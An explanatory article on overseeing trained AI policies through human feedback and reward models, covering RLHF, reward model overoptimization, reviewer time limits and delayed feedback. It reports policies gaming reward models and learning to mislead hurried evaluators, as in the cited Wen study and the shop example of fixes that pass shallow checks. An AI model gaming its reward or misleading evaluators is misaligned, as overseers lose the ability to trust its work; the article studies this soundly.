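# Overseeing learned policies with human feedback and reward models when people have little time or information

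## What does it mean to oversee a policy through human feedback?

Human feedback is one of the main ways people oversee trained AI systems. A person looks at something a system has done, or is about to do, and judges it. People can use that judgement to train the system further, to stop or correct it while it works, or to decide whether to use the result. Developers rely on human feedback when no one can write down a formula for success in advance, as with a helpful answer or code that a team can maintain, but people can often tell a good attempt from a bad one. Judging takes time and knowledge, though, and AI systems now produce far more work than people can inspect.

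The idea is older than today's language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to systems of the 2000s that learned from people's direct ratings and advice, and to two groups that independently proposed learning from comparisons between behaviours in 2011. Experiments in 2017 combined such comparisons with deep neural networks, and the method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), later became a standard stage in training language models.

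### A coding assistant as an example

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges a customer twice for one order. An engineer asks a coding assistant, an AI system that can read files, edit them and run commands, to find and fix the bug. The assistant works for forty minutes, opens sixty files and returns 1,800 changed lines with a half-page summary. The engineer has only ten minutes to review the work, so she will have to judge all of it from the part she has time to check.

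The assistant is a *policy*, a trained system viewed as a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. It observes the request, the contents of files and the output of commands, and it responds with the next edit or command. The rule is usually probabilistic, so the same request can lead to different work on another day. The sequence of situations and actions that a policy produces is a *trajectory*. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents a coding assistant's trajectory as a user's message followed by alternating actions and observations, until the user writes again. The 1,800 lines are only the end result of the trajectory, and they may not show whether the assistant changed a database halfway through.

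A *reward* is a number that rates how good an action or a whole trajectory is. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives rewards, and training adjusts its policy to increase the expected total reward. If the rewards at successive steps are r₀, r₁, r₂, …, the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Language model developers often simplify this by treating the entire response as one action with one score.

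Somebody has to supply the reward, and a hand-written one can measure the wrong thing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite a 2016 case in which a boat in a video game collected reward by circling and hitting the same target repeatedly. For code, automatic tests can serve as the reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat such checkable rewards as a complement to human feedback because they usually capture only a narrow notion of quality. At the shop, a test can check that one order produces one charge, but not whether the engineers will still understand the payment code next year.

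### From comparisons to a reward model

Training generates too many outputs for people to score each one, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them. These judgements are usually *preference comparisons*, in which an evaluator (a person who labels or compares outputs) sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one. Liu and colleagues point out that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

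In the basic loop, the policy produces pairs of outputs and evaluators compare them. Developers fit the reward model to these comparisons. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that its outputs get higher scores from the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the initial policy. Evaluators may compare some of the new outputs, and the cycle repeats, but people never see most of what the policy produces during training.

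To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two outputs, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward difference. The probability is 0.50 when the difference is 0, 0.73 when it is 1, and 0.95 when it is 3. Even at a difference of 3, evaluators choose the worse output in about one comparison in twenty. Under this model, evaluators make some mistakes, and they make more when the outputs have similar rewards.

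Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the model currently scores A one point above B and the evaluator chose A, the training penalty is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If she chose B, the penalty is 1.31. Training moves the scores towards her choice in both cases, but more strongly in the second.

The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the fit unchanged, as Liu and colleagues explain. One consequence for the shop is that an evaluator who compares two broken fixes still picks a winner, and the comparison doesn't record that both were broken.

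### Three rewards that can disagree

Oversight through a reward model involves three scores that are easy to confuse. The *intended reward* is the score a fully informed judge with enough time would give an output. *Human approval* is the score real evaluators give with the time and information they have. The reward model's score is a prediction of human approval. The table uses invented numbers from 0 to 1 to show how these scores might differ for three possible answers to the engineer's request.

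| What the assistant hands back | Intended reward | Human approval | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fix that works, clearly explained | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| A fix that fails when two payments arrive at the same instant | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| No fix, but a tidy summary and many new tests that check nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

In the second row, the engineer tries two ordinary payments, sees one charge for each and approves the change, although an expert with a free week would have found the fault. In the third row, she opens the test file, sees that it is empty and rejects the change, but the reward model predicts approval because approved work in its past labels tended to come with a summary and tests. More comparisons from the same hurried evaluators could correct the error in the third row but not the one in the second, where the reward model predicts the evaluators' judgment accurately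 and that judgment is wrong.

Wen and colleagues built an experiment in which all three can be measured. The policy wrote short programs, and a program counted as correct if it passed every test that came with the problem, 34 on average. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. In a pilot, evaluators had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own, 2.4 per program, so the researchers trained the policy with a stand-in reward for passing the two simplest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' judgements, close to the 0.63 between one student and another, while actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with those judgements. A rule that copied the evaluators' shortcuts therefore predicted their approval better than actual correctness did. The researchers made this rule by hand, but a learned reward model is also meant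 to predict evaluators' approval.

### When human judgement enters

During training, evaluators label outputs that have not yet affected anyone. To compare two fixes for the shop, an evaluator needs the request, both changes and some evidence of what each does when run. Evaluators have a loose deadline. Kaufmann and colleagues limit their survey to methods in which learning continues without waiting for the person, who need not always be present. A label that arrives a few days late harms no customer, but the policy may have changed by then, so the label may describe behaviour the policy no longer shows.

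Intervention happens while the policy is running, before an action takes effect. Suppose the assistant prepares a command to delete duplicate rows from the shop's live payment records. The engineer is now an *overseer*, a person responsible for judging, correcting or stopping a policy, and she needs to see the exact command and the records it will affect. Her earlier approval of the general plan gives little protection because, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes, a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single action.

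She must also respond before the command runs. Some systems wait for her. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, asks users by default to approve each action, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Others let the policy continue unless someone interrupts. In those systems, *latency*, the time between the policy's action and the overseer's response, determines what she can still prevent. In Anthropic's data, the median stretch of work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds before the assistant finished, asked a question or was interrupted. By early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of stretches lasted over 45 minutes.

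Few actions are irreversible. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions appeared to be, though a language model did the classifying and the company had limited visibility into its customers' systems. For these actions, the policy has to ask before it acts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* treats a request made after the action as notification, not control, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls for confirmation prompts before high-impact actions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that the overseer needs a correct understanding of the situation, an available way to intervene, and the authority and skill to use it. For example, an engineer who sees the prompt for a deletion also needs permission to cancel it.

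In review afterwards, the reviewer judges the finished work as a whole. She needs the result and, if she wants to know how the assistant produced it, a record of the commands it ran. She has until somebody relies on the result, which for the shop is when the new payment code goes live. After that, she can only find damage and begin repairs. Programmers usually review through a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can examine before it joins the shared code. A pull request also allows late intervention, because the reviewer can still reject the change after the assistant has finished.

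It is hard to establish how much review takes place. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in popular repositories and found no recorded review activity on 61% of them, though maintainers may have inspected some of these without leaving a comment. Developers can use people's verdicts for training, but few verdicts are recorded. Wang and colleagues divided real use of a coding assistant into 151,837 units of work, each running from a request to the assistant's signal that it had finished. They could link only 6% of these units to the acceptance or rejection of a pull request, and 4% to a measure of how much of the code survived into the final version.

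Overseers also act before there is any behaviour to judge. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers and found that they configured their agents in advance and planned the work with them, as well as monitoring and reviewing it.

### Too little time and too little information

The engineer can run short of time in several ways. She may respond after the deletion has gone through. She may respond in time but rush, basing her judgment on two test payments. Or she may review carefully but have so few hours that she reads only one change in ten.

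An information limit differs from a time limit because more time alone does not remove it. She may be unable to see what matters, for example when the assistant has changed a setting at the payment company, which leaves no mark in the code. Researchers call this *partial observability*, meaning that evaluators see only part of what the policy did or caused. She may also see everything but not understand it, for example when she reads the line that mishandles simultaneous payments without knowing that it is unsafe. A rough way to tell the two limits apart is to imagine giving her a free afternoon, which would let her run fifty payments instead of two but would not show her the payment company's settings.

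People face limits on both time and information in ordinary work such as code review. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at one large software company, of whom several hundred answered each question about obstacles to review. Of those who answered, 41% felt pressure to review faster at least half the time, and 35% said they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted at least that often. Also at least half the time, 33% found that a description lacked context they needed, and 27% encountered subtly incorrect code.

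The developers also compared the present with the time before AI-assisted programming. Pressure to hurry had increased for 42% of them and decreased for 13%, while missing context had become more common for 20% and less common for 47%. AI tools may be writing fuller descriptions while reviewers have less time to check them. These are self-reports from a single company with a response rate of 9%, and they cover code review in general, including changes that people wrote themselves.

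Lack of time and lack of information make each other worse. A badly explained change takes extra hours to understand, and a reviewer in a hurry skips the file that would have informed her. Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed dealt with both limits by treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This is faster than reading the code, but it can miss errors in any case the tests omit.

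### Scoring and filtering after training

A reward model can also do part of the checking after training. In best-of-N sampling, the policy produces N outputs for one request, the reward model scores them all, and the user receives only the one with the highest score. The policy does not change. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a reward model to read the whole trajectory of a coding attempt and estimate the probability that it had solved the task. Using this model to choose among up to 32 attempts raised one policy's success rate on 500 programming tasks from 51.6% to 62.0%, and a stronger policy's from 67.0% to 74.6%.

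The labels for that reward model came from running tests, and a model that predicts test results well may not predict what people will keep. Wang and colleagues found that scoring models trained only on benchmark tasks did no better than chance at telling which work succeeded in real use. A reward model that is good at picking the best attempt can also be unsafe to train on. Shum and colleagues compared two reward models that improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. One supported steady learning when they used it as the reward in training. With the other, training became unstable and eventually collapsed, because its scores separated good attempts from bad ones less reliably across the whole range. This weakness matters little when the only task is to find the best of a batch.

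## How does a reward model stretch a few hours of human judgement?

A policy that learns by reinforcement may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained policies to play video games and move simulated robots while people judged less than 1% of what the policies did.

### Two seconds at a time

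The policy starts by acting at random. Software shows an evaluator pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long. She picks the clip in which better things happen, or calls a tie. If she says she can't tell, the researchers discard the pair.

The reward model scores each moment of behaviour, which in the video games meant the last four frames on the screen. A clip's total is the sum of its moments' scores, and the two clips' totals replace r(A) and r(B) in the Bradley–Terry formula. A single choice between two 25-step clips can't show which steps made the difference, but over thousands of choices, moments that often appear in the winning clips get higher scores.

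Christiano and colleagues changed the formula to assume that an evaluator answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right answer is. The predicted chance that she picks the worse clip therefore never falls below 5%. In the plain formula, it shrinks towards zero as the difference between the clips grows. The change caps the training penalty for any one label at about 3.0, which limits the damage from a careless click on an easy pair.

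The policy trains on the reward model's scores as if they came from the game itself. As it improves, it produces new clips. The evaluator compares some of these, and her choices are used to update the reward model. The three processes run asynchronously. To get more from each label, the researchers favoured pairs of clips on which several copies of the reward model disagreed, although this made the results worse in some tasks.

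For each video game, evaluators made 5,500 comparisons between two clips of 25 steps each. They therefore saw at most 275,000 of the roughly 50 million steps on which a policy trained, or about 0.55%. Contractors typically took three to five seconds per comparison, and each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. A fuller version of the paper, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), estimates that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

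| Task | Human comparisons | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari video games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning in most games, but often short of training on the true score |
| Making a one-legged robot do backflips | 900, in under an hour | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Making a two-legged robot run on one leg | 800, in under an hour | Moved forward on one leg |
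| Driving level with other cars in a racing game | About 1,300 | Mostly succeeded, but changes of background confused the policy |

Nobody had written a reward function for the last three behaviours, and one would have been hard to program correctly. The researchers instead supplied the labels for an hour of comparisons.

The small amount of human time needed depended on how quickly a person could judge a clip. With very short clips, evaluators spent most of their time working out what was happening. With longer clips, judging time grew in proportion to clip length, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which that proportion held. They also told contractors to play each video game for five minutes before judging it, and to ignore how the policy had reached its current situation. This works when two seconds are enough to show whether a policy is playing well. The shop's engineer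 would learn almost nothing from two seconds of a forty-minute coding session.

### Where human labels fell short

To measure the effect of human error, Christiano and colleagues also trained policies with a simulated evaluator that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as effective as simulated ones to equally effective. In the video games, human labels often worked about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. The researchers suggested that the gap might come from mistakes, inconsistency between contractors working on the same run, or uneven working rates, which could bunch the labels around a narrow range of situations.

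In Qbert, a game where the player hops between blocks to change their colour, the policy trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level. Short clips of this game can be confusing, and more time to judge each clip might not have helped if the clip left out information the evaluator needed.

Human feedback sometimes trained a policy better than the programmed reward did. In one robot task, the researchers asked evaluators to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot stood upright, and this taught the policy more than the hand-written bonus for staying upright did. In a racing game, evaluators tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, which helped the policy before it could pass one. These comparisons are rough, since each result with human labels comes from a single training run, and one of the researchers labelled two of the robot tasks because time was short.

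Evaluators can also compare only what the policy has already tried, which is a problem in games where random play rarely leads anywhere useful. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), the policy first imitated recordings of expert play, then trained on a reward model fitted to both the recordings and evaluators' comparisons. Starting with imitation let it learn games that require a lot of exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

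### Why a reward model goes stale

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the beginning. In Pong, a table-tennis game, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but did not score, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. Early clips come from a policy that can barely hit the ball, so they probably show many missed balls and few winning shots. The reward model learned only part of what makes good play, and the policy was optimized for that part.

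This happens because training changes the behaviour that the reward model has to score. Suppose that evaluators at the shop compare early fixes and usually prefer the one that comes with a few tests. The reward model learns to score fixes with tests higher, and training makes tests more common. After a while the assistant submits four hundred tests with every fix. The reward model hasn't changed, and its labels all come from comparisons of the earlier policy's fixes. No evaluator has ever compared a fix with four hundred tests, so the score keeps rising because the reward model extends a pattern from fixes with three or four.

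The researchers dealt with this in the 2017 experiments by spreading the labels out. For each video game, they collected 500 comparisons from an untrained policy and the rest during training, at a rate that fell to roughly half its initial level after 5 million frames and a third after 10 million. They fitted the reward model only to the latest 3,000 labels, so that comparisons of recent behaviour kept enough weight. Evaluators had to be available throughout training, though no single label was urgent.

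### How far can training push a reward model?

Measuring the damage from a stale reward model takes many human labels, because people have to evaluate the policy at every stage. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human evaluators with a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized a policy against a smaller model and checked the results with the gold one.

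They needed a measure of how far optimization had moved the policy, and used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy is to produce each output than the old one was. It is zero when the two policies are identical. For best-of-N sampling, it equals log N − (N−1)/N, so even a large N moves the policy only a modest distance. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed these curves, where α and β are constants fitted to each experiment:

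Best-of-N sampling: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α describes the initial gain and β describes how quickly it erodes. For best-of-N sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. The table shows this effect with invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Outputs to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
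| about 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

In this example, picking the best of 22,000 outputs gives a result no better than picking the best of six. The small reward model's score would keep rising all the way down the table, so a developer watching only that score would miss this over-optimization and see no reason to stop. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after looking at results for up to 1,000 outputs, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

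Some of the shortfall is ordinary selection error. Suppose a reward model's score equals the gold score plus random noise that varies as much as the gold score does. An output that scores two points above average will be, on average, only one point better, because half of its lead is noise. This kind of error shrinks the gains but can't turn them into losses. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the model will keep scoring longer answers higher even when extra length no longer improves them.

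Larger reward models stayed reliable for longer. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many labels improved results substantially, while training on the same labels four times made no difference.

Developers limit over-optimization by penalizing the policy for drifting from its initial version. Liu and colleagues write this penalty as τ times the KL divergence, so a larger τ keeps the policy closer to where it started. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy, although they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

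Fresh feedback should help more. If developers divide the same distance d into k stages and fit a new reward model at each stage, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of βd log k, or about 1.4βd for four stages. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction but did not test it, and it assumes that every new reward model works as well from its new starting point as the first one did. Fitting new reward models also does not reduce the selection error.

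The gold model's score represents both human approval and the intended reward. This simplification means the experiment can measure how far a reward model departs from its evaluators, but not the harm caused when the evaluators are misled.

### What later work found about these curves

Some newer methods train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they also over-optimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting for answer length, an obvious possible cause, didn't remove the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

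Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the quality of possible responses as random draws from a bell curve with spread σ. The best of n such draws beats the average by roughly σ√(2 log n), which grows very slowly. A set of M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, so it can help a policy choose only among that many. The average gain in quality over the starting policy is therefore at most

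σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given request. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With few comparisons, letting the policy move further brings no more improvement and risks over-optimization. With a tight limit on movement, more comparisons are wasted.

To test the rule, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label comparisons, then trained much smaller models on between 600 and 300,000 of them (M). In the setting they examined most closely, the peak gain followed the square root of log M almost exactly (R² = 0.992), although log M fitted nearly as well (0.990). The pattern held when noise reversed a third of the labels. If the gain is proportional to the square root of log M, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only about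 40%.

This suggests that collecting more labels may not be enough to fix a reward model. However, Aouad and colleagues chose all their pairs in advance from a fixed policy's responses, and they did not study feedback gathered as a policy learns. They also used no human labels, and they selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy.

### How well do reward models predict people today?

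Developers usually test a reward model on pairs or small groups of answers for which they already know the right choice. The original RewardBench, once the most popular of these tests, has become too easy, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports top scores above 95%. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues built a harder version, *RewardBench 2* (2025), with 1,865 requests. For most of them, the reward model must find the one correct answer among four, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

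The best model in the test's 2025 results averaged 84.1%. It scored 96.7% on recognizing safe responses and 98.4% on recognizing answers that stayed on topic, but 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on precise instructions such as avoiding the letter "u". *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) includes the test among its five benchmarks.

Most of RewardBench 2 measures whether a reward model can identify a correct answer, not whether it can predict what people will choose. Some tests use human votes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes one with 16,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. *DualEval* (2026) reports a smaller test of two reward models, one proprietary and one public, on pairds for which the human voter had picked a clear winner, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

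| Type of request | Pairs | Proprietary model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Generic | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

Across all 891 pairs, the proprietary model agreed with the voter about 75% of the time and the public model about 62%. With samples this small, each figure could easily be off by several points. The public model did little better than guessing on coding, which is what the shop's engineer would need it for.

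Even a perfect reward model wouldn't score 100% on such a test. Evaluators sometimes choose the worse of two similar answers, and no model can predict those slips. People also want different things. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) criticizes the main benchmarks for relying on general standards of quality, such as correctness and helpfulness, when a person's preferences often depend on their circumstances. An accuracy of 75% may therefore reflect disagreement among evaluators as well as the reward model's mistakes.

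A reward model's good test score also doesn't guarantee that it will train a policy well. Malik and colleagues found that the policy's performance could drop significantly when the reward model came from a different model family than the policy, even if it scored higher on the benchmark. Every such test also uses a fixed set of answers, while a policy in training keeps producing new ones.

### Fresh feedback in writing

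A comparison gives the reward model one bit of information, even when the evaluator has spent half an hour reading and could say much more about what was wrong. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied whether gathering written criticism repeatedly during training reduces the number of expert judgements developers need. They focused on work that an expert can judge well but that a policy produces far too quickly for her to keep up.

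The experiments used two tasks where quality couldn't be checked automatically. In one, Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. Stronger language models stood in for the human expert, with Claude Opus 4.1 judging the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 judging the plans. They wrote a detailed critique of each piece and scored it from 0 to 100.

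Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the expert model's scores to find out how much improvement was possible. With around 100,000 scored samples, the stories improved by 39 points and the plans by 18. Ye and Benton called these gains the "performance gap" and judged each method that used fewer expert scores by the share of the gap it recovered.

The simplest way to reduce the expert's work was to have a copy of the small model do the grading, with the same instructions as the expert model. The two models' grades agreed to some extent, and at first both scores rose. Within a few hundred training steps, the policy had over-optimized, and the small model's score kept rising while the expert model's fell. At its best point before the decline, this method had recovered 8% of the gap for stories (about 3 points) and 39% for research plans (about 7 points). The researchers still needed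 some expert help to get these results, because they used the expert model's scores to decide when to stop training, though not to improve the grader.

#### Better instructions for the grader

Ye and Benton then tried to improve the small grader without retraining it. They gave the expert model ten graded examples and had it write a rubric, a detailed guide to what deserves a high or low score. They produced 10 or 20 rubrics, kept the three whose scores agreed best with the expert model's, and averaged their scores. After the policy trained for 50 steps, the expert model scored 100 new samples. If those scores had dropped significantly, the researchers collected new critiques and produced new rubrics. Otherwise, training continued.

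For stories, this recovered up to 35% of the gap with about 3,000 expert judgements, roughly 50 times fewer than direct training needed. For research plans, it also recovered about 35%, with 30 times fewer judgements, but the grader's original instructions did just as well, recovering 39%. In both tasks, nearly all of the improvement came before the second set of rubrics. Once a policy had learned to exploit the grader, new instructions did little to correct the grader's judgement.

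Showing the grader a few complete examples of expert grading helped little when every request used the same examples. Choosing examples separately for each story topic recovered about 35% of the gap and used about 5,000 expert judgements, but the same approach gave no improvement on research plans.

Most of the expert judgements in these experiments were used to check the reward model. Each rubric drew on ten critiques, while choosing between the candidate rubrics took 800 expert scores for stories and 960 for plans. A budget for an expert's time would need to include checking whether the reward model still works, as well as teaching it.

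#### Retraining the grader

Fine-tuning, which adjusts the grader's parameters, worked much better. The researchers trained the small grader model to reproduce the expert model's critiques and scores. At regular intervals, they collected critiques of the policy's latest work and trained the grader again.

| Task and setting | Critiques at the start | Critiques added each round | Steps per round | Gap recovered |
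|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, heavy | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
| Stories, light | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Stories, ultra-light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Research plans, heavy | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 100% |
| Research plans, light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 100% |

Closing the whole gap took three times fewer expert judgements for stories, and ten times fewer for plans, than it did with direct training on the expert model's scores. Closing 80% of the gap for stories took up to 20 times fewer. The first batch has to be large, because fine-tuning on only a few critiques made the story grader agree less with the expert model than before.

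The written criticism mattered a great deal. When Ye and Benton used the same number of story judgements as in the heavy setting but kept only the numerical scores, the policy over-optimized within 200 steps in every round. Each update made the grader agree with the expert model again, but the policy soon began exploiting a new weakness. In another version, a grader trained on the criticism alone did as well as one trained on both criticism and scores. Training on criticism alone would suit a human expert who can explain what is wrong with a plan but finds it hard to score it precisely.

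Ye and Benton also showed the value of feedback on recent work by training a new policy from scratch with the story grader from each successive round. The graders agreed with the expert model about equally well on the untrained policy's stories, but on stories written after several hundred steps of training, the later graders agreed with it more. Training with the second- and third-round graders fully recovered the gap. Training with the first-round grader, which had learned only from the untrained policy's stories, did not. Testing the graders' accuracy on the untrained policy's stories would not have revealed this difference.

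Ye and Benton found that choosing samples for feedback more carefully didn't produce a better grader than choosing them at random, either at the start or after the policy had changed. They tried picking the samples on which the small grader's repeated scores varied most, and those on which it disagreed most with the expert model. They tested this only for rubrics and examples, choosing from pools of about 100 samples, so selection may still matter when a grader learns from thousands of critiques.

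The researchers also did not find a reliable way to predict over-optimization. They used the agreement between the two graders to estimate how much each training step should improve the expert model's score. They nearly always estimated an improvement, even while the real score was falling. The stories could suddenly become incoherent or too long, which could undo the gains faster than the estimate allowed for. Developers still have to collect new expert judgements to find out whether training is helping.

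The study covers only two tasks, with one or two training runs per method, and no person graded anything. The expert model's story scores varied by four or five points when it regraded the same piece, but a language model doesn't get tired or skim as a person might. Ye and Benton didn't measure how long a person would take or what mistakes she would make. If a human researcher took 20 minutes to criticize one plan, the 3,000 critiques needed to start the lightest setting would take her 1,000 hours, compared with the five hours that contractors spent on a video game in 2017.

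## How can a policy learn from feedback that arrives late?

In the 2017 video-game experiments, evaluators judged recorded clips, so it was always clear which behaviour an answer referred to. Other researchers have a person watch the policy live and press one key for "good" and another for "bad". Nobody has to record and pair clips, and each signal can change the policy's behaviour within moments. But a fast policy keeps acting while the person sees what happened, judges it and presses a key.

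Suppose a simulated car chooses a new action ten times a second and turns the wrong way. If the evaluator presses "bad" 0.4 seconds later, the car has already taken about four more actions, and one of them may be the correction she wanted. An algorithm that applies her feedback to the latest action could penalize that correction.

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, suggest as a rough guide that a person can label every action when actions are several seconds apart, but not when there are several a second. Their slow task was Tetris, in which the policy placed less than one piece a second. Their fast task was Mountain Car, in which the policy acted about every 0.15 seconds to rock a car back and forth between two hills until it had enough speed to climb out.

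### Spreading one signal over several actions

Knox and Stone's method is called TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. It fits a reward model that predicts the evaluator's signal for each possible action, and the policy takes the action with the highest prediction. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, TAMER doesn't add up later rewards, because Knox and Stone assume that the evaluator has already considered where an action will lead. When she gives no signal, the reward model isn't updated, since she may have stopped paying attention.

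To handle latency, Knox and Stone treat it as a random quantity with a known distribution. Let f(x) be the probability density of a delay of x seconds between an action and the signal that judges it. Number the recent actions backwards from the signal, so that action 1 is the latest. If action i began tᵢ seconds before the signal and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it, its share of the credit is

cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from x = tᵢ₋₁ to x = tᵢ

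This is the probability that the evaluator was responding to action i. The shares add up to 1 because the method assumes that each signal has exactly one target. Knox and Stone also set f to zero below 0.2 seconds, reasoning that nobody reacts faster than that.

For the car with ten actions a second, suppose every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds is equally likely. The density over that range is 1/0.4, or 2.5. Each action lasts 0.1 seconds, so an action inside the range receives 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.25 of the credit.

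| When the action took place | Credit |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 seconds before the signal | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 seconds | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 seconds | 0.25 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 seconds | 0.25 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 seconds | 0.25 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 seconds | 0.25 |
| More than 0.6 seconds | 0 |

TAMER predicts the signal as the average of the reward model's scores for these actions, weighted by credit. If all four scores are 0 and the evaluator presses "good", worth +1, the prediction is too low by 1, and training raises all four scores, even though at most one of the actions earned the praise. Over many signals, however, the action she likes keeps receiving credit, while the actions around it vary and sometimes come before a "bad". If two actions always occur together, this kind of feedback cannot show which one she likes.

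Nine people used feedback to train policies for Tetris, and 19 did so for Mountain Car. At least a quarter of each group couldn't program. By the third game, the Tetris policies cleared about 66 lines per game. Most earlier methods had barely begun to learn by that point, though some eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. In Mountain Car, the human-trained policies did better on average than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for the first five attempts, and about as well after that.

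### When the assumed delay is wrong

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the simple reward model with a deep neural network that could learn from screen images. Nine people each spent 15 minutes training a policy to play an Atari bowling game and gave around 1,000 feedback signals. The software stored these signals and trained the network on them repeatedly. After seven minutes of training, the policies on average outscored the people training them.

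*Deep TAMER* also changed how the reward model uses credit. The original method moves the average of the four scores towards +1, so one action could score 4 while the others stayed at 0. *Deep TAMER* moves each score towards +1 separately. Warnell and colleagues thought this was closer to what people mean by a signal, but they didn't test the change on its own.

They did compare two assumptions about delay. One treated all delays from 0.28 to 4 seconds as equally likely. The other, which Knox and Stone had suggested, was a lopsided curve with an average of 0.56 seconds. The even distribution worked better, probably because people tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, two to four seconds after the throw. It gives just over half of the credit to actions taken two to four seconds before the feedback, while the lopsided curve gives them about 1%. The comparison was small, with nine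 people in one group and eight in the other.

The delay in bowling was therefore mostly time spent waiting for a result, so delay depends on the task as well as the person. It can also vary between judgements within a task. Suppose the evaluator of the simulated car notices an obvious swerve in 0.4 seconds, but needs 1.5 seconds to be sure that a slight drift is a mistake. The distribution in the table then assigns her "bad" to four later actions and none of it to the drift. If the car has started to steer back by then, training discourages the correction.

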